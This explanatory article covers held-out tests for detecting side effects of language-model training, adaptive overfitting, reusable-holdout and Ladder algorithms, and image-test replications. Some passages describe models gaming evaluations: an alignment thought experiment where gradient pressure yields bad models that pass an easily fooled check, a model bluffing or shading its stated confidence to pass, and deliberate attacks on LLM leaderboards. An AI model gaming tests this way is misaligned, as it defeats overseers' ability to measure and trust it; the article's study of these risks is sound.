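# Keeping Hard Reasoning and Metacognition Tests Out of Training to Detect Side Effects

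## What is held out, and from what

A held-out test is a set of questions that developers keep out of a machine-learning model's training, so that the score measures what the model can do with material it has not met. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, held-out tests can also detect side effects of training. Training a model on one task, such as solving mathematics problems, often changes its other abilities, for better or worse, because they all depend on the same stored numbers. To find these changes, developers have to measure abilities that the training did not target. Hard reasoning problems and tests of metacognition are especially useful for this. Metacognition here means a model's ability to judge its own answers and act on that judgement.

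Suppose a company wants its language model to get better at school arithmetic. It trains the model on 10,000 two-step word problems and writes three tests that it keeps out of training. Two of the tests are difficulty tiers, which are groups of problems of similar difficulty that can be compared with easier or harder groups. The easy tier has 500 new two-step problems, and the hard tier has 500 problems that need eight steps of the same sort. The third test measures confidence. It has another 500 problems, some short and some long, and after each answer the model must state how sure it is, from 0 to 100.

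### How a score becomes a training signal

A language model computes its replies using billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Lambert describes one common training loop in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model writes answers to training problems, a second model scores them, and an optimiser changes the weights slightly in response to the scores. For arithmetic, a short program can replace the second model by comparing the final number with the correct one. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this variant reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of open language models.

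Write $\theta$ for all the weights together, and let the reward $r(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ to problem $x$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training objective is the average reward over the training problems and the answers the model gives to them:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

One training step is then

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta)$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step and $\nabla J$ is the gradient, the direction in which each weight must move to improve the objective. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in *Deep learning*, picture a hilly landscape in which height stands for error and the gradient shows the steepest way down. With rewards in place of errors, the optimiser climbs. (Real systems usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.)

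The hard tier has a score as well, and that score also depends on the weights. Call it $T(\theta)$. The test is outside the training objective if nobody ever computes $\nabla T$ and no step follows it. This does not mean that training leaves $T$ alone. For a small step, the change in the hard-tier score is approximately

$$T(\theta_{\text{new}}) - T(\theta) \approx \eta\,\nabla T(\theta)\cdot\nabla J(\theta)$$

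The product on the right is positive when the direction that helps easy arithmetic also helps hard arithmetic, negative when the two directions conflict, and close to zero when they are nearly unrelated. These small changes can add up over thousands of steps. Developers normally run the test before and after training and compare the results instead of calculating the product.

Such a difference, good or bad, in an ability that training did not target is called side-effect generalisation. The last training stage of Tülu 3, which rewarded correct mathematics and replies that obeyed checkable instructions, may have had a beneficial side effect. The smallest model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended chat replies, rose from 33.5% to 34.5%, though a one-point change may well be noise. *Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026), a report on a Tamil-language model,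 describes a larger, harmful change. One of Google's Gemma models was also trained on about 144,000 conversations to turn it into a Tamil chat assistant, and its score for translating English into Tamil fell from 49.3 to 40.2 on a scale that measures overlap with a human translation.

### Training, validation and test sets

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarizes machine learning's old rule for dividing data as "anything goes" on the training set, with the test set used to rank the models. In practice, developers also use a third set, the validation set. They compute gradients only on the training set, use validation scores to choose between models or methods, and use the test set only for the final measurement. People sometimes swap the names "validation set" and "test set", and language-model teams often call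 the validation set a "development set", so it is safer to ask how a team used the scores than what it called the data.

Lambert and colleagues used a development suite to guide decisions during the project, and did not look at scores on a second, unseen suite until the models were final. The unseen suite covered the same skills with different tests, except for safety, which had no unseen test. A large gap between scores on the two suites would have shown how far their decisions about data, algorithms and settings had fitted the development tests in particular.

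A team can publish all its test data and still hold some of it out of development. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a plan for testing translation into two southern African languages, has 600 items. Every system will translate all of them, and the organisers will publish the full set. They mark 180 items as blind, but the only protection for these is the builders' promise not to look at them while working on their systems.

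Suppose an engineer at the arithmetic company saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 100 training steps and releases the one with the best easy-tier score. The model never trained on the easy-tier problems, but they were used to choose the checkpoint, so the easy tier is now a validation set. The company needs new two-step problems if it wants an unbiased final score.

### Three ways a test can still shape a model

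The most direct problem is contamination, where test items get into the training data. This can happen without anyone cheating, because developers gather enormous quantities of text from the web, and tests are on the web. Developers usually try to prevent it by searching the training data for test items. The filter in *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on another open model, looks for stretches of test text inside training documents and allows for inexact matches. These searches can miss items. Kumaresan and colleagues found that the exclusion list for their earlier fine-tuning had never contained FLORES, their main translation test, because a download had failed when they built the list. A filter that matches words can also miss a paraphrased or translated item. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) reasonably still count that as direct contamination, because keeping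 the item private would have prevented it.

Test scores can also influence a model when people use them to choose between versions. Lambert and colleagues checked their smaller model every 100 steps and kept the version that did best on two development tests, one of mathematics and one of instruction following. This is an ordinary and defensible use of a development set, but it means that those two scores helped decide which weights the public received, even though no gradient came from the test items. The same happens when a team tries ten learning rates, or ten methods, and keeps the best. The winning score is probably slightly too high, because the highest of ten noisy scores tends to be partly luck, and the theory of test reuse describes how quickly this bias grows. Kumaresan and colleagues disclose the problem. Their model chose the right tool on all 25 prompts of one test, but they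 had used the test to help choose the checkpoint and its tools had appeared in training, so they don't offer the result as evidence that the model uses tools reliably in general.

Resemblance is the hardest influence to police, because developers can make the training data look like the test without copying any of it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use the phrase "training on the test task" for any practice that brings knowledge of the test into training. A developer might add question-and-answer templates to the early training text, or choose a data mixture because it raises benchmark scores. Choosing the mixture this way is also a choice guided by scores, so the categories overlap. They regard these practices as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, rather than as misconduct, and it's hard to disagree, because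 a company that wants a model to do arithmetic will train it on arithmetic.

However, a test question's resemblance to training questions does change what the score means. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, compares a model that has seen three school mathematics questions with one that has seen 10,000. The fourth question may require real multi-step reasoning, while the 10,001st may only require completing a familiar pattern, even though both are new. The invented company used exactly 10,000 two-step problems, so a high score on the easy tier could come from either reasoning or pattern completion.

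The boundary is blurry in real projects too. Kumaresan and colleagues wrote some of their training conversations in response to failures on their own chat tests. A scan found no copied prompts, but some of the new scenarios matched specific test items, including all five safety items in one set. Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test set prevents only direct leaks of its items. Cases like this one support their argument, because developers' knowledge of the items can influence the training data even when the items themselves stay private.

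### Why hard reasoning and self-knowledge

Unseen test items can be very similar to the training data or very different from it. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an online essay, gives the example of an object-recognition network trained on some forks. It may later encounter one of those forks under new lighting, a new fork of similar design, or a wooden fork with two tines. The easy tier is close to the first two cases. The company can use it to check whether the model learned two-step arithmetic or memorised 10,000 answers, but it needs problems harder than those in training to check whether the gain extends any further.

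Harder problems also leave room to see a change. Lambert and colleagues got no gain on school mathematics from the last stage of training their 70-billion-parameter model, and they suspect this was because the model already scored 93.5%. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them.

A developer should know whether the problems in its hard tier are hard because they are long or because they need an idea that never came up in training, since the two kinds test different things. Suppose that a problem is a chain of steps, that each step goes right with the same probability $p$, and that one mistake ruins the answer. If easy problems have two steps and hard problems have eight, the model solves them with probability $p^2$ and $p^8$, so its hard-tier score should equal its easy-tier score raised to the fourth power. A model that scores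 70% on the easy tier before training should score about 24% on the hard tier ($0.7^4$). If training lifts the easy tier to 90%, the hard tier should reach about 66% ($0.9^4$). A large rise on the hard tier may therefore reflect only more reliable single steps. Real errors are less regular than this, and the formula doesn't apply to problems that are hard because they need a new idea.

One reason to hold out tests of self-knowledge is that the arithmetic reward does not depend on how sure the model claims to be. An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing never lowers the expected reward. Training could therefore improve the model's answers while making its confidence more or less informative, and the change in confidence would not affect $J$ or show up in the company's training curves. Users would eventually notice, because they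 can't check every sum and rely on some signal of which ones to check.

### Four results from the same training run

One simple way to score confidence is to take pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and count how often the model gave the right one higher confidence. A model whose confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right scores 50%. Here are four outcomes the company might find, all with invented figures.

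| | Easy tier | Hard tier | Confidence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 24% | 70% |
| Hard tier and self-knowledge rise | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| Only the hard tier rises | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Only self-knowledge falls | 90% | 24% | 60% |
| Neither moves | 90% | 24% | 70% |

If both scores rise, the model may have learned a habit that is useful well beyond two-step problems, such as checking each line of its working. Checking prevents some mistakes and reveals others, which give the model reason to be less confident. Because developers hope for this result, the company should search the training data for long problems before accepting it.

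A rise on the hard tier alone fits the chain-of-steps calculation fairly well, since 60% is not far below 66%. The model does each step more reliably but is no better at spotting its failures. Users still benefit because there are fewer wrong answers, but the higher accuracy is not a sign that the model's expressions of doubt are more trustworthy.

The model's score on the hard tier stayed at 24% when more reliable steps should have raised it, which suggests that the model learned something specific to two-step problems. It also became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, a side effect that a test of arithmetic alone would miss. One might expect this from a reward that doesn't penalize bluffing. A less worrying explanation is that training may have removed the mistakes the model used to be unsure about and left the ones it always believed. To distinguish between these explanations,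 the company can compare the model's confidence before and after training on only the questions it got right both times or wrong both times.

When neither score moves, training has most likely produced a narrow gain with no visible damage, which is fine for a company that only wants a two-step calculator. But the tests may have been too small or too hard to detect a modest change. (If the easy tier had also stayed at 70% while the reward on the training problems rose, memorisation would be the obvious explanation.) A disappointed company might add six-step problems to the training data, retrain, and find that the hard-tier score has risen. The model may have improved, but because the hard-tier score prompted the change, the hard tier has now served as a validation set. The company needs new eight-step problems to find out how much of the gain is real.

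## Theory: testing after training, and how a test wears out with reuse

The arithmetic company's use of its hard tier raises a doubt about held-out tests in general, because developers who adjust their methods until the scores look right are optimising for the test by hand. Probability theory suggests that this is still much better than putting the test in the training objective when developers make only a few crude choices, but that the advantage shrinks as they reuse the test.

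### Training against a test and selecting by it

A thought experiment from research on AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, shows how the two uses of a test differ. A developer has a long list of training ideas, only 10% of which would produce a good model, and a test that correctly classifies 90% of good models and 90% of bad ones. In the original, "good" means aligned, but it could equally mean that the model's stated confidence deserves trust.

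One way to use the test is to save it for the end. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, tests it, and throws it away if it fails, then starts again with another idea. Out of 1,000 models trained like this, 100 are good and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are bad, and 90 of those pass too. Bayes' rule puts the same count into a formula:

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.9\times 0.1 + 0.1\times 0.9} = 0.5$$

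Selection has raised the chance that a model is good from one in ten to one in two. Since 18% of models pass, the developer has to train between five and six, on average, to get one that passes.

The other way is to put a penalty for failing the test into the training objective. Here the thought experiment also assumes that the test is easy to get around, meaning that every bad model that fails has a neighbour with almost the same weights that is just as bad but passes. The gradient then leads from the failing bad model to the passing one, because that is the shortest way to remove the penalty. Almost every model passes in the end, so a pass carries no information and the chance that the model is good stays at about 10%. Unlike the 50%, this figure is not a theorem, because nobody can be sure what path the optimiser will take, and the penalty might happen to make good models more common.

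The argument depends heavily on those near neighbours. They are easy to imagine for a confidence test, which a model might pass by learning to state lower confidence on questions of a certain form. A large, varied set of eight-step sums makes them harder to imagine, because the easiest way to get new sums right may be to get better at arithmetic. Training on the hard tier would probably improve the company's model, but the company would lose its means of finding out how far practice on two-step problems carries over to longer ones.

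This problem is usually called Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, in its summary of Moritz Hardt's book on benchmarks, treats the law as a warning against putting competitive pressure on a statistical measurement. In the thought experiment, whether the law applies depends on how the developer gets a model to pass. Random retrying doesn't change the mix of good and bad models among those that pass, whereas gradient descent on the penalty does, by producing bad models that pass.

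The 50% also depends on generous assumptions. If only 1% of ideas work, and a good model is just twice as likely to pass as a bad one, the odds go from 1:99 to 2:99, and a passing model is good only about 2% of the time. Combining tests would help if their errors were independent. Seven such tests would multiply the odds by $2^7 = 128$, so a model that passed them all would have about a 56% chance of being good. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that bluffs on one test of self-knowledge probably bluffs on the next.

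Ideas may also succeed or fail together. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being good, as before. If the first pass comes on the second attempt, the chance is only 10%, and if it comes on the third, about 1%. So a developer who keeps retraining until something passes should trust the pass less after every failure. Averaged over all these cases, the chance of a good model is still 10%, because selection helps only if some ideas on the list work and others don't.

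Another objection is that the original training objective has no special status. It already has some relationship with the test, and adding a penalty might raise both the share of models that are good and the share that pass. A higher pass rate matters when retraining is expensive, because a developer who can afford only three runs has a 45% chance of getting at least one pass. This is a reasonable point about building good models on a budget, but it has less force for tests meant to detect side effects, because a test can't detect them once every model has learned to pass it.

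The most important objection in practice is that developers don't retry at random. They look at which ideas scored well, try variations on those, and aim for the highest score rather than just a passing one. The longer they continue, the more the process resembles slow gradient descent by people. Statisticians have worked out a good deal about how slow it is.

### How lucky is the best of many scores?

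Take a model that would answer exactly half of all possible questions correctly, and give it a test of $n = 200$ questions. Its score will usually miss 50% by a little because of which questions happened to be on the test. The typical size of the miss is the standard error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

That is about 3.5 percentage points, so roughly a third of such tests would give a score below 46.5% or above 53.5%.

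Suppose a team tests 150 such models, all equally good and with independent errors, and keeps the one with the highest score. The largest of 150 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.65 standard errors above the mean. The winner therefore scores around 59%, and all 9 extra points are luck. The same calculation for other numbers of models and items gives these average excesses, in percentage points.

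| Equally good candidates | Test of 200 items | Test of 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| 150 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 3.6 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove a general upper bound on it in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*. If $k$ models are chosen before anyone sees a score, the best score exceeds the best model's true accuracy by at most $\sqrt{\ln(2k)/2n}$ on average. For 150 models and 200 items, the bound is about 12 points, so the 9-point excess above is within it.

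Real candidates are rarely equally good, so selection usually does find better models. If the models' true accuracies also vary by about 3.5 points, the winner will score about 13 points above the average candidate, and half of that lead will be real. Real candidates also share many errors. Checkpoints from a single training run get mostly the same questions right, so 150 of them have far fewer than 150 independent chances of a lucky score. Either way, retesting the winner once on 200 new questions would give a score with only the usual 3.5 points of noise.

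### When the next choice depends on the last score

The luck in the example stays modest because the team settled on its 150 candidates before it saw any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write out the standard guarantee for this situation. Hoeffding's inequality, a classic result about averages, limits the chance that one score is far from the truth. Adding up that chance over $k$ models gives

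$$P(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

The error limit grows slowly with the number of models tested. Suppose a team has 10,000 test items and accepts a 5% risk that any score's error exceeds the limit. The limit is then 1.4 points for a single model and 3.0 points for a million models chosen in advance.

The guarantee fails once scores on the test influence which model comes next. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model chosen without any knowledge of the test items. For any one such model, very few possible selections of items would give a badly misleading score. But every score carries a little information about the particular items in use, so a team that responds to scores can drift unintentionally towards a model that scores higher on these items than it would on others like them. Statisticians call such choices adaptive, and the resulting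 overstatement is adaptive overfitting.

*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine-learning textbook (Hardt and Recht, 2021), gives a simple method that makes the drift as bad as possible. It submits $k$ "models" that answer yes-or-no questions by flipping coins and keeps those that score above 50%. A final model then answers each question by majority vote among the ones kept. With 150 coin-flippers and 200 questions, a rough calculation puts the average model kept at about 53%. The vote combines those small advantages, so the final model scores about 69% on the test and 50% on new questions. Keeping only the best coin-flipper would have given 59%. The vote gains the extra 10 points from the same 150 scores, without anyone seeing the test's answers.

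Hardt and Recht prove that the error from this recipe is at least on the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$. For models chosen in advance, the worst error is on the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. With 10,000 items ($n$) and 1,000 models ($k$), and ignoring constant factors, the first error is about 32 percentage points and the second is less than 3.

They explain the damage with a tree. The root is the first model a developer submits. Its score can take $n+1$ values, from no items right to all of them, and each value may lead the developer to a different second model, whose score may lead to a different third, and so on. After $k$ rounds the tree may hold about $(n+1)^k$ models. The developer will submit only $k$ of them, but nobody knows in advance which ones, so the guarantee has to cover them all. The logarithm of that number, $k\log(n+1)$, replaces $\log k$ in the bound. One way to try to protect a test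 is therefore to make the tree smaller.

Any protection has limits. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) cites proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can accurately answer more than about $n^2$ adaptive questions from $n$ items if the person asking is an adversary who knows the true distribution of the data.

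Developers are not usually adversaries, and they don't submit models that guess at random. Researchers who made new versions of heavily used image tests found much less overfitting than these bounds allow. Hardt and Recht suggest two partial explanations. Models in practice resemble one another, so many branches of the tree lead to nearly the same model. Researchers also tend to publish and build on only models that clearly beat the previous record, so most scores never start a new branch.

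### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, to make the tree smaller. It stands between the developer and the hidden test items, which they call the holdout set.

1. The developer submits a model.
2. The algorithm computes the model's average score on the training data and on the holdout.
3. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point with a little random noise added, the algorithm returns the training score. The developer learns only that the scores are close.
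4. If the scores differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout score with random noise added, and takes one unit off a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a database without exposing any one person's record. Here the test items take the place of the people. Replacing any one item would hardly change the probability of any series of replies, so a developer cannot tune a model to the quirks of particular items. Dwork and colleagues prove that the replies can stay accurate even if the number of questions grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the developer overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size.

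They first simulated data in which each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so every classifier's true accuracy was 50%. A simulated analyst had 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 in an ordinary holdout. She looked for attributes that correlated with the label, checked each correlation on the holdout, and discarded attributes whose correlations were too weak or had opposite signs in the two sets. She then built a classifier from the 500 strongest remaining attributes. It scored over 63% on both the training data and the holdout. The holdout score was too high because she had already used the holdout to select the attributes.

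This is a version of Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst uses the same data to pick promising variables and to fit a model, and finds seemingly strong evidence for relationships that don't exist. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) concludes more generally that standard significance levels don't account for the many analyses a researcher could have chosen to run or leave out.

When the analyst accessed the holdout through Thresholdout instead, the overfitting essentially disappeared. The reported accuracy could still be off by up to 4 points, because that was the threshold Dwork and colleagues had set. In another simulation, they gave 20 of the attributes a real connection to the label, and Thresholdout still let the analyst find a good classifier.

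The simulations are more encouraging than the theorem. Dwork and colleagues ran them with a weaker setting than their proof requires, and they say that the constants in the proof are not meant for direct use. Taken literally, the theorem would require about 28 million test items to give a developer 100 replies accurate to within five points, with 95% confidence and a budget of five surprises, while a hard-reasoning test may have a few hundred items.

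Still, the idea suits the search for side effects rather well. Dwork and colleagues note that the algorithm uses the training score only as a guess at the answer, and any other guess would do. A developer who keeps eight-step problems out of training has no training score on them, but can use a forecast instead. The arithmetic company could submit, for example, "the confidence test will stay at 70%". If the forecast is nearly right, the company learns only that little changed, and the test loses very little of its value. A score far from the forecast uses up one unit of the budget, but these are the changes the company wants to find. The drawback is that a four-point threshold would miss a real fall of three points.

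Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler algorithm, SparseValidate, which answers only yes or no and stops after a set number of alarms. Without a stopping rule, yes-or-no answers to 20 questions can form more than a million different records. If the algorithm stops after one alarm, only 21 records are possible, because the alarm can come at any of the 20 questions or not at all. The tree stays small because the developer's later choices can depend on the test in only 21 ways.

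### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt made the tree smaller for a different setting, public competitions. Kaggle, a company that hosts such contests, lets teams submit predictions repeatedly and ranks them on a public leaderboard. To stop teams from overfitting to the public scores, it holds back part of the test data for a final ranking, limits how often teams may submit, and to some extent rounds the scores. Blum and Hardt wanted a public leaderboard that would stay accurate however cleverly teams used it.

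Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps track of the best score so far. It scores each new model on the hidden items. If the model beats the best score by more than a fixed step, the algorithm publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step. Otherwise, it publishes the old best score again. Suppose the step is one point and the best score is 70%. The algorithm publishes 70% if the new model scores 52% or 70.6%, and 71% if it scores 71.4%.

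With a step of one point, the published record can change only about a hundred times between 0% and 100%, even if a team submits a million models. The other replies repeat what the team already knew, so they create no new branches in the tree. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a well-chosen step, the published record's error relative to the best model's true accuracy is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, whereas an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with $\sqrt{k}$. They also prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than the order of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even for models chosen in advance.

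Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, added randomness to the algorithm and improved the rate at which error falls with test size from $n^{-1/3}$ to $n^{-0.4}$. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the error takes eight times as many items under the original bound and a little under six times as many under the new one. Besides competitions, the paper covers hyperparameter tuning (choosing settings such as the learning rate) and early stopping (watching a score to decide when to end training), so it is relevant to any team that saves checkpoints and releases the best one.

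Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. Under a deliberate attack, Kaggle's ordinary leaderboard quickly became less accurate as submissions accumulated, while the Ladder's estimates became only slightly biased. On real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the two leaderboards were very similar, with no statistically significant differences. The Ladder did no harm in that competition, but little overfitting had occurred, so the evidence that it helps comes from the attack.

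The guarantee weakens when one person can collect replies through several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed to keep the error at a given level grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company whose ten teams each have separate access to the hidden test and share what they learn is in much the same position as one team with ten accounts.

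A more basic problem for detecting side effects is that the Ladder tracks the best model so far, so it returns the same result whether a model has stayed the same or become much worse. A developer could not use it to find out whether arithmetic training has damaged the model's self-knowledge. One solution is to reverse the algorithm and publish a score only when it falls clearly below the lowest so far. The proof still works because it treats right and wrong answers symmetrically. The company would then have a reliable record of the worst damage, without reports of small rises and falls that might tempt it to adjust its methods.

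### More sub-scores, more winners

The Ladder protects a test that ranks models by one number. Modern test batteries usually report a score for each task instead, and different readers care about different tasks. In September 2026, Allouah and Duchi asked how this affects the Ladder's guarantee.

A test might have two criteria, each measured as an error rate, so lower is better. Model A arrives first, with errors of 10% and 90%, followed by model B with 40% and 40%, then model C with 90% and 10%. For a reader who weights the criteria equally, B sets a new record with an average of 40%, down from A's 50%. C averages 50%, so it would not set a record on a leaderboard with equal weights fixed in advance, but its 10% error is a record for a reader who cares only about the second criterion. With many criteria, a long series of models can each be the best for some choice of weights, and each new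 record reveals some information about the test items.

Allouah and Duchi calculate how large a test must be to keep all of these records accurate over $k$ adaptive submissions, whatever weights readers choose. If the number of criteria is fixed, the required size grows like $\log k$, as it does for a single score. Once the number of criteria reaches some constant multiple of $\log k$, the required size grows like $\sqrt{k}$, the same rate as for giving an accurate score to every model submitted. Between these two cases, the required size grows exponentially with the number of criteria. If the number of submissions rises from 10,000 to a million, $\log k$ rises by half, while $\sqrt{k}$ rises tenfold.

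Publishing less detail does not necessarily help. Allouah and Duchi show that the $\sqrt{k}$ penalty remains even if the test reveals only the name of an approximately best model for each set of weights, with no scores.

They then attacked four real benchmarks for language models, using saved results instead of running any models. They picked two existing models with different strengths and built thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigned every question to one of the two. They compared two feedback rules. Under the first, called Pareto feedback, the benchmark released a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. Under the second, it released only an overall score, and only when that score set a new record. The attacker then combined the successful routers by majority vote, much as in the coin-flipping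 recipe.

The attacker got feedback from one part of the test items, and the other part stayed closed until the end. Allouah and Duchi counted a false winner when the final router ranked first among the genuine models on the reused part but not on the closed part. These are the rates over 250 trials for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Items in the reused part | False winners, multi-criteria feedback | False winners, single score |
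|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

No final router ranked first on the closed part in any trial, so every apparent victory was false. The effect of the extra detail is clearest on HELM Lite, where multi-criteria feedback gave the attacker information about nearly 13,000 random routers in an average trial. With a single score, the attacker almost never learned about any of them, because random routers hardly ever beat the genuine models' record.

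In the single-score column, a determined attacker still produced a false winner 48.5% of the time on average, even though the leaderboard reported only new records. The rate ranged from almost zero to about 75%. Requiring a minimum margin before releasing anything reduced the problem. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point lowered the rate to 66.8% with multi-criteria feedback and 8.4% with a single score. Larger margins can keep genuine improvements from being reported, though.

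These were attacks, with 32,768 submissions on three of the benchmarks and 2,048 on LiveBench, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development has the same problem. People who train language models make far fewer attempts and don't choose them at random. Ordinary development could become more like these attacks as AI agents take over more of the search for better methods, because agents can try many more variations than people can. Agents did this kind of search in a study by Anthropic that used hidden benchmarks.

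A battery for side effects can easily have dozens of criteria. For example, four subjects at two difficulty levels, each scored for accuracy, calibration, discrimination and abstention, make 32 sub-scores. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right, discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and abstention is declining to answer when the model doesn't know. The theorem doesn't give the constant needed to work out whether 32 is too many for a thousand submissions. But a team that sees all 32 scores after every training run, and can decide afterwards which ones matter, has little reason to rely on the Ladder's guarantee.

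Allouah and Duchi's results suggest ways to limit the damage. If developers fix one set of weights in advance and release only the weighted total, the number of criteria no longer matters. If they need separate scores, comparing models on one criterion at a time is much safer than allowing any mixture. The $\sqrt{k}$ penalty then appears only when there are about as many criteria as submissions. This applies only if developers withhold the full set of sub-scores, because anyone who has them all can compute any mixture.

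Dropping the sub-scores altogether would be a mistake here. If hard reasoning improves by four points and discrimination falls by four, an equally weighted total stays the same and hides the side effect that the battery was built to find. It would be better to divide the items into two parts. Developers can read every sub-score on the first part as often as they like and use it as a validation set. For the second part, someone outside the team can record all the sub-scores but report only a few comparisons that the team named before training. Once the team sees the rest, it should expect to write new items before the next round.

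## Observation: what fresh copies of well-used tests show

Worst-case theory puts a limit on how much repeated use can damage a test. To measure the damage from ordinary use, researchers have built new versions of well-known tests by the same methods as the originals and run existing models on both. A model should score about the same on both versions if it has learned the skill, and worse on the new one if its developers have fitted it to the old questions.

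A lower score can have other causes, though. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the drop into three parts. Let $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$ be a model's scores on the two tests, and let $P_{\text{old}}$ and $P_{\text{new}}$ be the scores it would get on an unlimited supply of questions like those in each test. Then

$$A_{\text{old}}-A_{\text{new}}=\underbrace{(A_{\text{old}}-P_{\text{old}})}_{\text{overfitting}}+\underbrace{(P_{\text{old}}-P_{\text{new}})}_{\text{difficulty}}+\underbrace{(P_{\text{new}}-A_{\text{new}})}_{\text{chance}}$$

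Chance contributes little to the score difference if the new test is large. With 10,000 questions, it contributes at most about one percentage point in either direction, with 95% confidence. The effects of overfitting and difficulty are harder to separate, and doing so requires scores from more than one model.

Scores from many models can help show whether a drop on the new test comes from overfitting or from harder questions. Later models were developed after more years of tuning on the old test, so if tuning has inflated scores, they should lose more on the new one. Their lead over earlier models should shrink, and some should fall in the ranking. Harder questions should lower every model's score and leave the ranking roughly unchanged. This check would miss overfitting that had inflated every model's score by the same amount, because the result would look just like a harder test.

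### Two image tests, rebuilt

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures, each showing one of ten kinds of thing, such as a frog or a ship. Researchers had competed on its 10,000 test pictures for almost ten years when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set to match, described in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*. They traced each picture back to its search keyword in the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from, then took new pictures from the 250 most common keywords in the same proportions. The proportions matter because the most common kind of "airplane" in CIFAR-10 is a stealth bomber. One researcher chose pictures using the original student labellers' instruction sheet, and another checked the choices. They removed near-duplicates and finished the new set of about 2,000 pictures before running any models on it.

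A year later they did the same for ImageNet, a much larger test with 1,000 categories, using 10,000 new photographs from Flickr. These are some of the results from the 2019 paper.

| Test | Model | Old test | New test | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
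| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Every model lost far more than chance could explain, but the ranking hardly changed and the better models tended to lose less. On CIFAR-10, a straight line fits the scores well:

$$A_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,A_{\text{old}} - 72.7\%$$

Two models that scored 90% and 95% on the old test would score about 79% and 88% on the new one, so a five-point lead grows to more than eight points. On ImageNet the slope is 1.11. If the progress from years of tuning had not been real, the slope would have been below 1.

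That leaves difficulty as the most likely explanation, and Recht and colleagues found good evidence for it on ImageNet. They paid online workers to pick out the photographs that showed a given category, and called the share of workers who picked a photograph its selection frequency. They then built three new tests from the same pool of candidates, all with correct labels. The original test's photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

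| How they chose the new photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest frequency in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 |

A seemingly minor choice about which photographs to keep changed the average score by 14 points, more than many researchers would expect from overfitting. This makes the size of any single drop in score hard to interpret.

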